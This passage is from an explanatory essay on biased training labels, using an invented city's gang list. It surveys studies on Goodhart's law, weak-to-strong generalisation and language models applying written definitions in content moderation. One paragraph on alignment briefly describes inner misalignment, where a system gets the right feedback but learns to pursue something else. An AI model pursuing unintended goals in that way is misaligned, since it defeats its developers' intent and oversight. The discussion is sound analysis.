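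The health data give a firmer result. The researchers trained one model to predict cost from 150 predictors and another to predict it from 128, leaving out past costs and demographics. For every programme size they tried, the smaller model selected more Black patients and more patients who went on to have at least three chronic conditions. The hospital records are the same synthetic ones, but the result shows that removing information can partly make up for a poor label.

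In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) treated admissions officers' scores for 1,112 applications to a master's programme as the truth, then created a biased label by raising men's scores and lowering women's. They trained models on this label using embeddings of the application documents. A simple model could identify an applicant's gender from these embeddings almost perfectly, with an AUC of 99.6%. At the largest bias they tried, an average of 2.5 points each way on a scale from 4 to 20, almost no women were left in the top fifth.

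The researchers then had language models score each application on 396 criteria that admissions staff considered relevant. Models using only these criteria were worse at predicting the biased label than models that also had the embeddings, but better at predicting the original score. Anyone who chose between the models by testing them against the biased label, as is usual, would therefore have picked the wrong one. The researchers acknowledge that the method has limits. When they simulated a bias towards economics, business and engineering graduates, the quality of the selected class still fell, because the criteria included the applicant's subject. A police department that listed "contact with members" among its criteria would have the same problem.

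### Goodhart's law and the wrong objective

Goodhart's law, usually put as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", does not explain every bad label. The officers' 2,000 wrong marks did not depend on a target or a model, and they would be just as wrong if nobody had used the list. Ordinary model fitting then extended the error to 2,000 more people, without anyone pushing for higher scores.

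*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) summarises research on failures that do need optimisation pressure, meaning that someone selects on the measure or tries to change it. It cites a division by Manheim and Garrabrant into four variants, which a gang score can illustrate:

- Regressional: people with the very highest scores owe them partly to error, so they are less likely to be members than their scores suggest.
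- Extremal: a pattern that holds for ordinary scores fails at the top. Moderate contact with militants may suggest membership, but the person with the most contacts may be a journalist. SKYNET's high score for Ahmad Zaidan could be an example.
- Causal: changing the measure doesn't change the thing itself. A city can halve its recorded membership by deleting files, and the gang will be just as large.
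- Adversarial: people learn the rule and get round it, for instance by no longer texting one another.

The harm from selection depends partly on how large the rare errors are. If all the errors are modest, choosing higher scores keeps finding more of what one wants, but if a few are enormous, cases with those errors dominate the top of the list. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls the result weak when further selection becomes useless and strong when it makes matters worse. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) extends the analysis to cases where the error and the goal are related, as they probably are for a gang score, and also finds that very large errors can make heavy selection harmful.

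The police can reduce the harm from pressure by using the score only to choose whom to interview, or by not rewarding officers for the number of names they add, but these steps wouldn't raise the 20% precision of the original list.

People who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their developers intend, draw a similar distinction. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra et al., 2026) describes the outer alignment problem as the difficulty of giving a system accurate feedback. Inner alignment concerns a system that gets the right feedback but learns to pursue something else. Marking associates as members is an outer problem. If officers marked only real members, but those members all used one phone company and the model learned to look for that company, the problem would resemble an inner one. More varied data would fix the phone-company error but not the officers'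 definition. The comparison is rough because inner alignment usually refers to systems with goals of their own, which a simple classifier doesn't have.

### Strong models trained on weak labels

One line of research seems to contradict the formula at the start of this section. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes an experiment by Burns and colleagues in which a GPT-4-level model learned from labels produced by a GPT-2-level model. The stronger model became more accurate than its teacher and closed a substantial part of the gap between them. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalisation.

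The formula holds for a model that fits its labels completely. But a large language model has already learned a good deal from huge amounts of text during pre-training, and it might not copy the teacher's mistakes. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) concludes, from theory and tests on hundreds of model checkpoints, that pre-training is what allows the student to overcome even the teacher's systematic bias.

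That is good evidence that a better model can sometimes repair a label, but it removes only some errors. Harris and colleagues suggest that students tend to correct messy errors but learn errors that follow a simple rule, and "mark anyone who texts a member" is a very simple rule. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) shows that the gain can vanish even with unlimited labels. This may happen when a minority group's share of the teacher's training data differs from its share of the data the teacher labels. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) adds that the most accurate teacher isn't always the best one, because the result depends on which of its errors the student inherits.

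Harris and colleagues tried telling the model how its feedback was flawed. They trained a small language model on politically slanted articles, named the slant in each prompt, and afterwards asked for unbiased writing. The model was even-handed 65% of the time, compared with 50% after the same training without the descriptions. But before training on the slanted articles, it had been even-handed 82% of the time. If a police department knew which officers count contacts, it could try the same thing by noting who they are.

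These experiments also have an agreed standard for judging which answers are better. If a strong model's labels for "gang member" differ from the officers' labels, they are probably closer to how people generally use the term, which may or may not be what the city or its youth workers mean.

### Language models with a written definition

A more promising proposal is to give the model a definition instead of examples. *CoPE* (2025) points out that many earlier filters had a fixed list of harms, so changing the standard meant retraining the filter. With a current language model, a moderator can edit the written policy and run the old cases again.

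In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested foundation models as content moderators on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky that members of the team had labelled by hand. On 1,000 random posts, the best model, given Bluesky's full policy, scored 0.60 on F1, which combines precision with the share of violations found. Bluesky's own system scored 0.22. The team also judged that 35% of posts resembling those Bluesky had moderated were violations Bluesky had missed. Giving the models detailed rules as well as category names roughly halved the number of posts they flagged and brought their results closer to the human labels. The two commercial models cost at most about one or two cents a post.

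The comparison is limited because only about 27 of the random posts were violations. Bluesky also doesn't publish its human moderators' rules, so the team used its own reading of the policy, and some of the "missed" posts may have been acceptable under the real rules. The comparison still suggests that a written policy can now do much of what once required thousands of labelled examples.

Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) are less optimistic in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*. They asked four models to judge the same texts under different criteria, including whether the writer has a harmful intention and whether the text gives usable instructions. A question about how to get away with murder is unsafe under the first criterion but safe under the second, since it contains no instructions. One model called it unsafe under both. When these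 two criteria called for different labels on a chatbot conversation, the models got both right only 6% to 17% of the time, despite good scores on the usual benchmarks.

Newer models have since overtaken GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest in that test. The correct labels also came from another model's scores and a set of cut-offs, although a panel of five people mostly agreed with them. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, tested a more recent model, GPT-6 Astra, on 1,244 questions that gave a familiar word a new meaning. It followed the stated meaning 99.8% of the time, while a smaller model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, did so 63% of the time. The best models now have little trouble following a simple definition.

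It is harder for a model to notice that a definition is missing. When Wu and Xiao removed the new meaning, GPT-6 Astra nearly always used the ordinary one. In a related test, 41% of DeepSeek V4 Flash's errors recurred in all ten repeated answers. For redefined common words, its stated confidence distinguished wrong answers from right ones no better than chance. An agency may define a familiar term such as "gang member" in its own way, so a team that hopes the model will flag unclear cases shouldn't rely on the model's stated confidence. Research on model judges suggests that letting the model answer "either would be reasonable" may work better.

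Real documents are also harder than test questions. On questions about commercial contracts, supplying the contract's definition raised GPT-5.6 Terra's accuracy only from 79% to 84%. The definition corrected 163 answers, but it made 83 correct answers wrong and left 157 errors in place. Some of those questions were faulty, and others depended on parts of the contract that the model hadn't seen. *Case as Judge* (2026) also warns that minor changes to a policy's wording can alter decisions about the same content.

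Relabelling with a language model needs some human checking. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, collected 13 million labels from 18 language models for 37 social science tasks and used them to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even the best models' labels led to the wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, judged against conclusions from human labels. Analysing just 100 human labels produced false findings in about 10% of cases, while combining human and model labels without a correction produced them in 30% to 40%. Newer models would probably do better, but a team can check this with 100 human labels. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* describes a sensible division of labour, in which a language model picks out the labels most likely to be wrong and people review those.

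In the invented city, a language model could read the files on all 3,000 marked people and apply a definition such as "takes part in the gang's crimes or takes orders from its leaders". If the files describe what each person did, the model might remove most of the 2,000 associates from the list in an afternoon. If the files contain only texts and a photo, or give no reason at all, like many of Chicago's gang cards, no reader could tell which people to remove. When the police and the youth workers have different definitions, the model can apply both and list the people they classify differently. A label-choice audit would then take much less work, though the city would still have to choose a definition.

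### An experiment that would decide

Researchers could compare these remedies directly on a category that officials have labelled loosely. They would start with a blind review of a random sample of cases, like the one proposed for gang lists, and then build five classifiers:

1. a standard model trained on the original labels;
2. the same model with ten times as many original labels;
3. a much stronger pre-trained model with the original labels;
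4. the standard model with labels that a language model reassigned using the written definition;
5. the standard model with a few hundred of the reviewers' labels.

Each classifier would flag the same number of new cases, and the researchers would measure its precision against both the original labels and the reviewers' judgements. Reviewing 300 flagged cases per classifier would be enough to tell a precision of 20% from one of 33%.

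If more data and the stronger model improve precision only against the original labels, they are reproducing the loose rule more accurately. If the stronger model also improves against the reviewers' judgements, pre-training has repaired part of the label. Relabelling would succeed if training on the new labels worked nearly as well as training on the reviewers' own, and if the language model changed its labels in the right cases when the definition changed. The researchers could also check whether the language model marked as unclear the cases that the reviewers couldn't resolve.

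Online comments would be the best place to start, because mistakes do less harm and reviewers can read the same text as the model. The researchers could then repeat the experiment on gang files. If relabelling worked for the comments but failed for the files, the most likely reason would be that the officers hadn't recorded what people did.
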